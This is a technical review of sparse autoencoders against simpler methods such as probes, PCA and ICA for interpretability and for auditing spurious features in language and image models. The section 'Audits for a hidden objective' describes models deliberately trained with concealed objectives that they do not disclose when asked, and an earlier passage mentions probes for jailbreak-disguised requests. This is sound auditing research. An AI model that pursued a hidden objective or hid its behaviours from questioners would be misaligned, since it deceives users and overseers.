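Researchers have run larger and stricter comparisons of SAEs with simple methods on language models than on images, and SAEs did worse in most of the language-model tests. Nearly all of these tests start from a concept already named and labelled, which Peng and colleagues consider the wrong use for an SAE. But a few concern spurious features that nobody had labelled, and simple methods did well there too.

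### Probes on 113 tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAEs help train better probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page, and recorded the activations of the language model Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text. Their SAE probe picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic regression to those latents alone. The competing methods, which used the raw activations, were logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

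The group simulated a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. They then compared test scores with and without SAE probes among the options. With up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner who could use SAE probes chose one on 14 of the 113 tasks, which slightly lowered the average score. Results were similar with very small training sets and with very unequal classes. When the group corrupted up to half of the labels, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression on average.

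They also did worse on many of the eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The best latent had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not activate on the French phrase at all. A latent for rulers could fail in the same way, by responding to one clinic's white plastic rulers and missing another's steel ones.

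These results agree with what Klotz and colleagues found for images and are good evidence that someone with labels should train a probe. One contributor to the discussion of the forum post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* argues that the results matter little to anyone who wanted SAEs only for unsupervised discovery.

### A shortcut in the punctuation

One of the 113 tasks, telling text written by ChatGPT 3.5 from text written by people, did turn into a test of discovery. A single latent reached an AUROC of 0.82, but it seemed to respond mainly to full stops and other punctuation. This led Kantamneni and colleagues to check how the texts ended. The AI's texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. The probe takes only the activations at the last token as input, so it could use this difference as a shortcut.

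Nobody had labelled the texts for punctuation or suspected it in advance. The SAE needed only the class labels, as ConceptScope does with images.

The group then looked for the shortcut without an SAE. They ran the ordinary logistic regression for the same task on 2.8 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text, and listed the tokens with the highest scores. These were mostly punctuation as well. The equivalent for images would be to train a classifier on water birds and land birds, run it on a large collection of unrelated photographs and look at the highest-scoring ones. If they show empty lakes, the classifier responds to water. This test takes very little compute, but the comparisons of ConceptScope with Domino and FACTS did not include it.

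The tie slightly overstates the case against SAEs. The researchers ran the baseline after they had already found the pattern with the SAE, and a pattern in a list of tokens is easier to see when you know what it is. A classifier also has only one direction. If it relies on lettering, rulers and a colour cast at once, its top images may show only the strongest of these or a confusing mixture, while an SAE could have a latent for each. Kantamneni and colleagues make a similar point, and add that existing websites with descriptions of latents make SAEs convenient. An auditor using the baseline could remove the first shortcut, retrain and look again, but nobody has measured how well that works.

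In a second case, the problem was the labels themselves. A latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text did not match many of the labels in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. When the group had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, the majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. Logistic regression exposed the same kind of error, but the latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences, which makes sense because it had not been trained on the faulty labels. Over all the sentences, the two were about equally accurate, so the latent must have done worse than logistic regression on those with correct labels.

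The group also tried to remove shortcuts using descriptions of latents, as an auditor might hope to do with an SAE. For three of the tasks with shifted test data, one language model described the eight most predictive latents and another ranked them by relevance to the task. On two of the tasks, keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052. The shift had lowered the AUROC by much more than that, so shortcuts that someone could spot from the descriptions were not the main cause of the drop.

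### Why Google DeepMind gave SAEs lower priority

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, published a similar result in a 2025 research update. They wanted to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised by a jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around a model's safety training). They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, from different datasets and with different jailbreaks. They expected a probe with only a few latents to ignore minor spurious correlations and so do better on the new prompts.

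An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single SAE latent could not fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fit the training data but did worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, to see how much information the SAE had lost. Its performance was 0.002 lower than that of a probe on the original activations for familiar kinds of prompt, and 0.048 lower for the new ones. An auditor who checked an SAE only on familiar data would have underestimated the loss more than twentyfold.

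Smith and colleagues did not think this result alone was enough to change course. But other groups had found that SAEs also did worse than simpler methods at steering models and at removing dangerous knowledge from them, and most of the cases where SAEs beat proper baselines involved rather contrived tasks. The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they do better. The team decided to do less research on improving SAEs and speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

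The team still recommends SAEs for some uses, including finding spurious correlations in data. Its harmless prompts came from the Alpaca dataset and its harmful ones from HarmBench. One of the latents that best separated the two seemed to respond to question marks, and only Alpaca contained questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before comparing the probes, so the linear probe's near-perfect score depended partly on what the SAE had revealed. The researchers doubted that they would have noticed the question marks from linear probes alone, although running a probe on unrelated text, as in the punctuation case, might have revealed them.

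One of their explanations for the failure is that an SAE may represent spurious features just as well as genuine ones, so a sparse probe would be no more likely to use the genuine ones. This is bad for probing but encouraging for auditors, who want spurious features such as the question mark to have their own latents.

### SAEs with random parts

If the usual scores show that an SAE has learned real features, an SAE that is prevented from learning them should score much lower. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by fixing parts of an SAE at random values before training. They made three versions:

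- With a frozen decoder, the latents' directions stay random, and the SAE learns only when each latent should be active.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
- With a frozen encoder, each latent responds to a random pattern, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and the directions.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on one layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B. The probing columns give the accuracy of a probe that uses the best latent or the best five, where guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language.

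| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline comes close to the trained SAEs on every measure. The paper's summary says the baselines "match fully-trained SAEs", but it takes the best baseline separately for each measure. Across all the layers and models the group tested, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better at one-latent probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20. Each version had only three training runs, so some of the differences that weren't significant may also be real.

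The soft-frozen version also has plenty of room to learn something about real features, though it can't copy them exactly. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that point, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. By comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

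A language model given a short description of a latent could predict when the latent would be active, with 88% accuracy for the soft-frozen SAE and 90% for the trained one. Differences this small make the scores weak evidence, so an auditor can't conclude from a clear description of a latent that the SAE has found a feature the model uses.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. The rarest features appeared in about one input in 300,000 and the most common in 6%. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, while TopK recovered 43%. If recovery had followed frequency exactly, those three designs would have missed every feature that appeared in fewer than about 3% of inputs. They would then also miss a feature like a ruler that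 appears in 1% of skin photographs. TopK would have found features that appeared in at least about 0.1% of inputs. Real encoders may have fewer features per dimension, but the result agrees with the theoretical argument that SAEs tend to use their latents for common features rather than rare ones.

### A benchmark for removing spurious correlations

Researchers compare SAEs for language models with a set of tests called SAEBench, and one of these tests is about spurious features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *SAEBench*, call it spurious correlation removal. It uses short biographies and product reviews. For example, the researchers train a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier learns gender along with profession. They then find the $n$ latents most responsible for the output of a separate gender probe,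 set them to zero and test the profession classifier on biographies with all four combinations. The score is

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

where $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy before the removal, $A_{\text{abl}}$ its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ the accuracy of a classifier trained without the bias. If those were 60%, 75% and 90%, the score would be 0.5.

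The test needs gender labels, so it measures removal rather than discovery. It also compares SAEs only with one another. For the biographies, deleting the gendered words from the text is much simpler and also works well.

In the original results, larger dictionaries scored worse on this test for every design except Matryoshka SAEs. This finding is useful to an auditor only if the score is reliable, and Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, recommends that nobody use it.

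To find out whether the score rewards better SAEs, Chanin used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each and measured how closely their directions matched the true ones. He also built a perfect SAE by hand, with the 4,096 most common true features as its latents. With the usual setting of ten removed latents, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. The rank correlation between the score and true quality depended on how many latents the test removed:

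| Latents removed | Correlation with true quality |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | +0.65 |
| 100 | −0.15 |
| 500 | −0.64 |

A plausible reason is that a good SAE represents gender with one latent. Removing ten then deletes nine others, some of which may help to identify the profession. In a poor SAE, gender is spread over many latents, so removing hundreds does less unnecessary damage. The correlation with ten latents removed also fell as low as −0.10 in some variations of the artificial data. Each run used only 9 to 12 pairs of features, so the exact figures are uncertain. But scores were also unreliable in tests on a real language model, where two of four SAEs scored lower the longer they trained, even with ten latents removed.

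The same problem could affect images. DIAL did much better on Waterbirds with a Matryoshka SAE than with a BatchTopK one. This may be because the Matryoshka SAE represents backgrounds better, or only because the number of latents that DIAL removes suited it better.

Chanin found other tests more reliable, especially a version of one-latent and few-latent probing that uses the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues. But small differences in this test can still be due to chance when the SAEs are similar. On several other measures, each of three random starting points for training gave a different winner among four variants. Chanin also cites a finding that only about 30% of an SAE's features reappear when it is retrained from a different starting point. An auditor with one SAE could miss an artefact by chance, and most of the image studies trained only one SAE of each kind.

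### ICA and PCA on language models

Most of these tests leave out PCA and its rotated relatives, the methods that look most promising for images. Liu and Han (2026, *ICA Lens*) compared SAEs with PCA and with ICA, a close relative of Varimax, on GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. Their version of ICA rescales the principal components to equal variance, then rotates them to make the values along each direction as far from normally distributed as possible.

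On eight sets of probing tasks, ICA did about as well as public SAEs and consistently better than PCA when the probes used the same number of features. If ICA and PCA keep the same components, they contain the same information, so most of ICA's lead over PCA must come from its choice of axes. Plain PCA is therefore an unfairly weak baseline to represent methods that need no dictionary training, including in Beattie and colleagues' comparison on labelled scenes.

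ICA also beat the SAEs at disrupting a probe for one class without affecting the others, as long as the test removed few features. This result is weaker evidence, because the test is the other one in SAEBench that Chanin advises against. At the standard setting, its score did not correlate with true quality. Liu and Han mention this problem. They did not run PCA on this test.

A second expert used new prompts to test 127 of the first annotator's high-confidence descriptions of ICA components, and judged 121 supported and six partly supported. Descriptions of less obvious components might have been supported less often.

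ICA takes less computing power than training SAEs. Liu and Han fitted ICA to a million activations per layer, whereas the public SAEs for Gemma 2 took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. But ICA can be unstable. A standard version on raw activations converged in only two of GPT-2's 12 layers, and several adjustments, including a looser definition of convergence, raised that to ten. Like PCA, ICA can find at most one direction per dimension, so these results don't show that it could find thousands of rare features.

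### Audits for a hidden objective

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere. They trained a language model to do whatever it believed the reward models used in training would favour, even when users would not want it. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where it made no sense. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

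Three teams found the objective by using SAEs, unusual prompts and searches through the training data. The fourth team, which could prompt the model but had neither its weights nor its training data, failed. This exercise is closer to real discovery than any of the probing tests, because the teams did not know what they were looking for. But the successful teams had the training data as well as the SAEs, so their success can't be credited to the SAEs alone. In a follow-up, searching the data by meaning with ordinary text embeddings was also a good baseline.

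*AuditBench* (2026) compares tools more systematically by having an AI agent investigate 56 language models with different sets of tools. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours that it does not disclose when asked. Tools that examined a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent prompts to the model. Some tools that produced good evidence on their own did not make the agent more successful, perhaps because it could not use that evidence well.

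### From text to images

The results on labelled concepts probably carry over from text to images. Labels give a probe the same advantage in both, and the image studies that included probes generally agree. The main exception is Ahsan and colleagues' result with very few labels, which they did not compare with simply removing a direction.

The doubts about random baselines also apply to image models. In the comparison on satellite embeddings, an SAE with fixed random directions covered more classes than one of the three trained SAEs. Two other image studies found a much clearer gap between trained SAEs and their baselines, but those baselines were untrained SAEs or random vectors, which are weaker than the baselines Korznikov and colleagues used. Korznikov and colleagues also examined Joseph and colleagues' public SAEs for CLIP, comparing the top images for rarely active latents with those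 for latents of SAEs with random weights. Some trained latents in two of the four layers looked clearer, but many in the other two were ambiguous. The group judged this by eye and gave no scores.

SAEs face weaker competition in images than in text, at least from methods that work through language. Prompting is less likely to compete with SAEs here because an image encoder returns only a list of numbers. An auditor can question a language model and read its replies, which may be why prompting did so well in *AuditBench*. Searching the training data by meaning is also harder for images, because many organisations that use an encoder have no access to its training data, and an auditor can't describe a trace of JPEG compression in a search query.

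Running a classifier on unrelated data should also work for images, but the results may be harder to interpret. In text, every token has its own activations, so the top results can isolate a single token, such as a full stop. A photograph usually contains many things. If a classifier's top results were photographs of harbours, the auditor would still have to work out whether the water, the boats or the gulls mattered. Cropping the photographs or scoring individual patches could help.

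The SAEBench removal score had a different problem in the Waterbirds image test, which *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* dropped because the encoders did not seem to pick up the spurious correlation. The score divides by the accuracy gap between a biased probe, trained on the usual training set, and an unbiased one, trained on a balanced set. If the two are about equally accurate, the denominator is close to zero. If the biased probe were 94% accurate and the unbiased one 95%, an improvement of half a point would count as removing half of the spurious correlation. The researchers found the score too noisy to use and suggested trying other correlations, such as coloured digits.

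Those encoders may represent both birds and water so clearly that a probe with enough training images can identify the birds without using the background. A classifier for rarer species, trained on fewer images, could still come to rely on it. The result also doesn't apply to every encoder, since Chen and colleagues' probe on a small CLIP model did pick up the correlation.

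## What label-free auditing needs from a feature-finding method

To find a spurious feature that nobody has named, an auditor has to extract features from the embeddings, rank them, name the top-ranked ones, judge which are not part of the label's meaning, and test whether the model relies on them. SAEs, PCA, NMF and clustering only extract features, so the audit can succeed or fail for reasons that have little to do with the extraction method.

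### Where the dictionary matters

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* separates extracting concepts from estimating how important they are, and shows that the second step can work the same way for any dictionary. Suppose a linear classifier has weights $w$, and the dictionary rebuilds an embedding $x$ as a sum of directions $d_j$ with strengths $z_j$. Then

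$$w^\top x \approx \sum_j z_j\,(w^\top d_j)$$

and each term is the contribution of one feature, whether it is an SAE latent or a principal component.

But a ranking can only order the features the method finds. In the ruler and ink example, suppose the classifier relies on rulers and ignores ink, so $w = r$. With separate directions, the ruler contributes 1 to the classifier's score for a ruler image, and the ink mark contributes nothing to the score for an ink image. PCA's mixtures, $c_1$ and $c_2$, each contribute 0.5 for a ruler image. For an ink image they contribute 0.5 and −0.5, which cancel. Both mixtures look important, and the top images for $c_1$ show both artefacts, so the auditor can't tell which one matters.

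Fel and colleagues tested extraction separately, using twelve sets of collages. Each collage combined four objects from a pool of 9 to 20, and every method got one dictionary entry per object. The score was how accurately the best entry indicated whether an object was present. On DINOv2, k-means scored 77%, PCA 80%, ICA 81%, a TopK SAE 81% and Semi-NMF 83%. None of these methods did well, since always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the size of the pool. The group's own archetypal SAE, which builds its directions from weighted averages of real embeddings, scored 95%. With so few objects, the test doesn't cover the case where features outnumber dimensions.

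### Naming, judging and testing

Feature names are easy to generate but hard to check. Choi and Lim compared GPT-4o's names for ConceptScope's latents with names from a second model, and the average similarity in an OpenAI text-embedding space was 0.86. But names with different meanings can score nearly as high, as "textured" and "knitted fringe" did at 0.81. An auditor should therefore look at the images as well as the names.

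People may also fail to recognise a problem when they see it. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) reports that heat maps of the image regions a model relies on helped users find biases in simple settings but were of little use in complex ones. Dictionary features may work better because they show what the model responds to as well as where. However, the comparisons of SAEs with PCA on labelled scenes and satellite embeddings did not test whether people could pick out spurious features.

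ConceptScope automates part of this judgement by using CLIP to measure how much each concept matters to the class name. Choi and Lim repeated this step with three CLIP models trained on different data, and their classifications agreed well (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged 0.875). But all three models could make the same mistake, such as treating a colour cast as part of the class.

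The last step doesn't need a dictionary, because once someone has thought of rulers, they can paste a ruler into photographs and see whether the classifier's answers change. Suppose that in 400 photographs this turns 20 right answers into wrong ones and four wrong answers into right ones. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 0.15% of the time. The auditor should also paste in an unrelated object of the same size, in case any added object confuses the classifier.

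### The labels each method uses

The table covers the published procedures, including some that only detect or remove a feature. The last column is about choosing an SAE, a layer or a threshold, which can require labels even when the search does not.

| Method | Class information | Name of the suspected feature | Labelled examples of it | Model errors | Labels for choosing the dictionary or threshold |
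| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConceptScope | Labels and names | No | No | No | No |
| DIAL+ | Names | No | No | No | Probably needed, since results vary by SAE |
| DIAL | Names | Yes | No | No | Needed in practice, for the same reason |
| Zeroing SAE latents in CLIP | Labels | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for the threshold |
| Rotated PCA, as used on Waterbirds | Names | Yes | No | No | Only the number of components to choose |
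| NMF with the gradient score | Labels | No | No | Yes | Yes, from datasets with known biases |
| Domino and FACTS | Labels | No | No | Yes | No dictionary |
| CB-SLICE | Labels | Yes, in a list of concepts | Yes | Yes | No dictionary |
| Word list with SpLiCE | Labels, to compare classes | No | No | No | A fixed vocabulary |
| Orth-Cali and TIE\* | Names | Yes | No | No | No dictionary |
| TIE | Names | Yes | Yes, for every image | No | No dictionary |
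| Linear probe | None | Yes | Yes | No | No dictionary |

All the methods that search for an unnamed feature use class labels or at least class names. They need these because a feature is spurious only in relation to a label. Water, for example, is spurious for identifying birds but essential for identifying lakes. Without a task, an auditor can list what a general-purpose encoder represents but can't tell which of those features are spurious.

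The rotated PCA row depends on how Zhao and colleagues chose concepts to remove. An auditor could instead rank the same 50 components by how much they differ between classes. PCA would then require class labels but no captions about backgrounds, just like ConceptScope.

### The cost of inspection

Suppose an auditor tests every feature for a difference between two classes at the 5% significance level. If no feature really differs, 16,384 latents would give about 819 false alarms and 256 principal components about 13. (Latents active on only a few images can't reach significance, so the true number for an SAE may be lower.)

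A stricter threshold removes most of these false alarms. Dividing the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. A difference then has to be about 4.7 standard errors from zero with 16,384 latents, compared with 3.7 with 256 components. Detecting the same difference takes roughly 50% more images with the latents than with the components, even though there are 64 times as many features.

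The correction affects rare artefacts most. Suppose the two classes are the same size and a latent is active only on images with rulers. Even if every ruler is beside a benign lesion, the latent needs about 20 ruler images to pass with 16,384 tests, or 14 with 256. If 1% of photographs contain a ruler, a collection of 1,000 has about ten ruler images, so the latent would fail with either number of tests. An auditor with a small collection should therefore use the statistics to rank latents, without discarding all those that fail the test.

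Auditors spend most of their time reviewing real differences that belong to the label, such as beaks and feathers. At one minute per feature, reviewing 16,384 latents would take 273 hours, while reviewing both ends of 256 principal components would take less than nine.

ConceptScope shows how a ranking can reduce the number of latents to inspect. It starts with 32,768 latents, keeps 3,103, scores the strongest 20 for each class and flags an average of 2.45 per class. At that rate, a two-class task would leave about five candidates and a 1,000-class task about 2,450, though some concepts would appear under several classes. Inspecting 2,450 candidates at a minute each would take about 41 hours, while training the SAE took roughly 22 hours on one GPU, based on the time per step that Choi and Lim report.

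Each of these filters can remove the feature the auditor is looking for. ConceptScope discards latents whose average strength across ImageNet is above 0.1, which could remove a colour cast that affects most of the collection. Within each class, it ranks latents by their average strength over all images and patches. If a ruler appears in 10% of benign photographs and covers 5% of each one, a latent that responds only to the ruler, with a strength of 10, has an average of just 0.05, so a weaker latent that responds to skin everywhere could easily rank higher.

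### Training the same SAE again

An SAE starts from random values, so training it again on the same data can give different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by pairing each latent in one SAE with a latent in another so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They counted a pair as shared if the directions the two latents write and the patterns they respond to each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of latents were shared for an SAE with 131,000 latents on the language model Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for one with 32,768 latents on the much smaller Pythia 160M.

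They then trained nine SAEs on Pythia. About 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of reappearing in each run, only about 1% would be missing from the other eight. So some latents appear in nearly every run, while others are unlikely to appear again. Many of these rarer latents had clear descriptions, so an auditor can't dismiss them as noise. But pooling all nine SAEs would leave about 100,000 latents found only once, far too many to inspect.

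The least active latents tended not to reappear, so a latent for a rare artefact may be missing from some runs. By contrast, ConceptScope's scores on NICO++ barely changed across four separately trained SAEs. That test uses common settings such as grass and rocks, which may each have a usable latent in every run even if most of the dictionary changes.

Fel and colleagues compared SAEs with two forms of NMF on DINOv2. Their stability score is the average cosine similarity between the directions in two dictionaries $D$ and $D'$ after the best pairing $\Pi$:

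$$\text{Stability}(D, D') = \max_{\Pi}\ \frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(D^\top \Pi D'\big)$$

where $n$ is the number of directions and each has length one.

| Method | Stability | Variance explained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAE, JumpReLU | 0.54 | 90% |
| SAE, TopK | 0.54 | 90% |
| SAE, plain ReLU | 0.71 | 84% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.93 | 67% |
| Convex NMF | 0.93 | 55% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.93 | 89% |

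Fel and colleagues read a score near 0.5 as meaning, roughly, that half the concepts survive and half are new. The same average could arise if every direction moved by 60°, although Paulo and Belrose did find two distinct groups of latents. NMF's scores are high partly because similar directions are easier to pair. The directions in its dictionaries, and in those of the relaxed archetypal SAE, are much more similar to one another than those in the TopK SAE.

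The archetypal stability result is in dispute. Li (2026) reports in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* that a later study traced the stability to how the SAEs are initialised and how the metric works. Fel and colleagues' published pseudocode does initialise the dictionary from k-means cluster centres in a fixed order, so two runs that share those centres start with the same directions.

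PCA has no random start, so repeating it on the same embeddings gives the same components apart from their signs. But the components can change when the images change. *A Holistic Approach* extracted concepts from different subsets of ImageNet classes and scored PCA at 0.38–0.43, NMF at 0.14–0.17 and k-means at 0.04–0.08, where lower scores mean more stable concepts. These scores are on a different scale from the SAE scores above. When two components carry nearly equal variance, changing a few images can mix them. Varimax might help, but the study didn't include it.

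Li looked at whether matching latents have the same effect on an image encoder. He trained five SAEs in each of three settings, removed one latent at a time, and recorded the change $\delta$ in the encoder's output. He then removed the matching latent in another SAE and recorded the change $\delta'$. A pair passed if

$$\frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2} \le 0.25$$

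where the sums run over the test images.

| Encoder and layer | Latents per SAE | Matched pairs that passed | Sampled latents that passed in all four other SAEs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 368 of 640 |

Almost no pairs passed in the controls, which included SAEs with random directions, so the trained SAEs do have something in common. But a close match in direction doesn't guarantee that a pair will pass. At DINOv2's layer 6, 208 of 512 pairs failed although both of their cosine similarities were above 0.7. Splitting doesn't explain most failures, because replacing the matching latent with a weighted combination of all the latents in the second SAE raised the number of passes only from 304 to 345.

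These SAEs were trained on only 4,000 images, and Paulo and Belrose found that longer training improves agreement, so larger SAEs trained on more data could do better or worse. Li also couldn't test whether matching latents keep the same meaning, because fewer than one latent in ten could be named using the object labels. The result gives auditors a reason to test a classifier's reliance on a feature by editing images, because an auditor who removes a "ruler" latent may get a different answer after retraining the SAE, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

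### Replacing the SAE's encoder

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, think that part of the instability comes from the SAE's encoder, which has to estimate the code in a single step. Their method, ConSDL, instead solves for the best code for each input $x$:

$$\min_{a \ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - Wa - b \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1$$

where $W$ is the current dictionary and $b$ a constant offset. It then re-estimates the active entries without the penalty, which would otherwise shrink them, and updates the dictionary. An extra penalty discourages similar directions from being active together.

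The table shows agreement between runs on CLIP ViT-B/16, with 12,288 latents, about 128 of them active. The last column is the correlation between the activations of matching latents.

| Design | Similarity of directions | Correlation of activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matryoshka | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| BatchTopK | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Plain ReLU | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| TopK | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| iSAE | 0.68 | 0.59 |
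| MP-SAE | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| ConSDL | 0.78 | 0.74 |

Matryoshka SAEs did best on labelled scenes and with DIAL, but they are the least repeatable here. A design that matches known concepts well can therefore still give an auditor a different list of features each time.

Across two image encoders and two language models, ConSDL's agreement was 17.6% higher than the SAE average for directions and 35.9% higher for activations. The gains over the best SAE on each measure were 1.9% and 13.3%. ConSDL also takes about 11 times as much compute to train as a plain SAE of this size. On CLIP it produced about 9,000 latents that reappeared across runs, compared with 4,000 for the plain SAE, but some of these split a broad concept such as "beer bottle" into bottle necks, bubbles and glasses of beer, which can leave auditors with more latents to inspect.

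Choi and colleagues did not test ConSDL on spurious features. On artificial data it recovered nearly all the true features, and across methods, agreement between runs correlated with recovery (0.90 for directions and 0.99 for activations). But the features in that data occurred independently of one another, whereas a spurious feature tends to occur with a class. Agreement between runs also doesn't prove that a feature is real, since PCA would return the same mixture of rulers and ink marks every time.

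### What it means to find nothing

These methods can find an artefact only if it appears in the audit images. If it appears in one image in 1,000, a random collection of 1,000 images has a 37% chance of not containing it.

The feature also has to be in the embeddings. This limit is harmless if the auditor uses the embeddings of the encoder under audit, because a classifier built on them can't use information they don't contain. It matters when the auditor uses one encoder to look for problems in another model's training data, as Choi and Lim do with CLIP in ConceptScope. They say their concepts can't go beyond what CLIP represents. For medical audits, they recommend training the SAE on medical images, perhaps with a different encoder.

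A feature may have no dictionary entry of its own even if it is in both the images and the embeddings. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. For example, if every benign lesion had a ruler beside it and no malignant one did, the ruler and the benign appearance might share an entry. A person might still notice the ruler in that entry's top images, but would have to edit it out to learn whether the classifier relied on it.

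How reassuring a failed search is depends on how often such searches succeed. Let $\pi$ be the auditor's initial probability that the model relies on an unknown spurious feature, and $s$ the chance that the audit would find it. If the audit never confirms a feature wrongly, the probability after finding nothing is

$$\frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + 1 - \pi}$$

If each of the five steps works 80% of the time, independently of the others, then $s$ is about 33%, and an initial probability of 50% falls only to 40%. If $s$ were 90%, that probability would fall to 9%.

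An auditor can roughly estimate $s$ by having a colleague add artefacts, such as rulers, watermarks or slight colour casts, to some images of one class at several frequencies, then checking which ones the audit finds. The estimate will probably be too high, since artefacts that someone thought to plant are likely to be easier to recognise than unknown ones. Still, the test would show whether the procedure can find an artefact present in 1% of images, which a benchmark like Waterbirds can't.

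### Which methods suit which auditor

A hospital checking a skin-cancer classifier has class labels, a list of suspected spurious features and perhaps a few thousand images. It can label examples of rulers, ink and coloured patches and test those directly, then cluster the classifier's errors. To look for features it hasn't thought of, PCA with Varimax rotation is a sensible next step, because someone can inspect both ends of 50 components in less than two hours and the collection may be too small to train a large SAE well. If the hospital has a much larger set of similar images, an SAE could add rarer candidates.

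Domino and FACTS are less useful for auditing a classifier that makes few errors. The auditor can instead compare classes using SAE latents, rotated components or, if the encoder is CLIP, a long list of words. These three lists miss different features, so trying more than one is worthwhile. The test on edited images is the same for a feature from any of them.

SAEs make the most sense for a large, varied collection with many classes, where PCA could have too few directions. The auditor should train at least two SAEs. Latents that appear in more than one are easier for someone else to check, but a highly ranked latent is still worth inspecting if it appears in only one.

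The developer of a general-purpose encoder has the hardest job, because other people will choose the tasks. The developer can train small classifiers for a range of likely uses, audit those, and publish the dictionary so that users don't have to train their own. A user who can only send images to the encoder and receive embeddings can still fit PCA or an SAE, train a probe, and test edited images.
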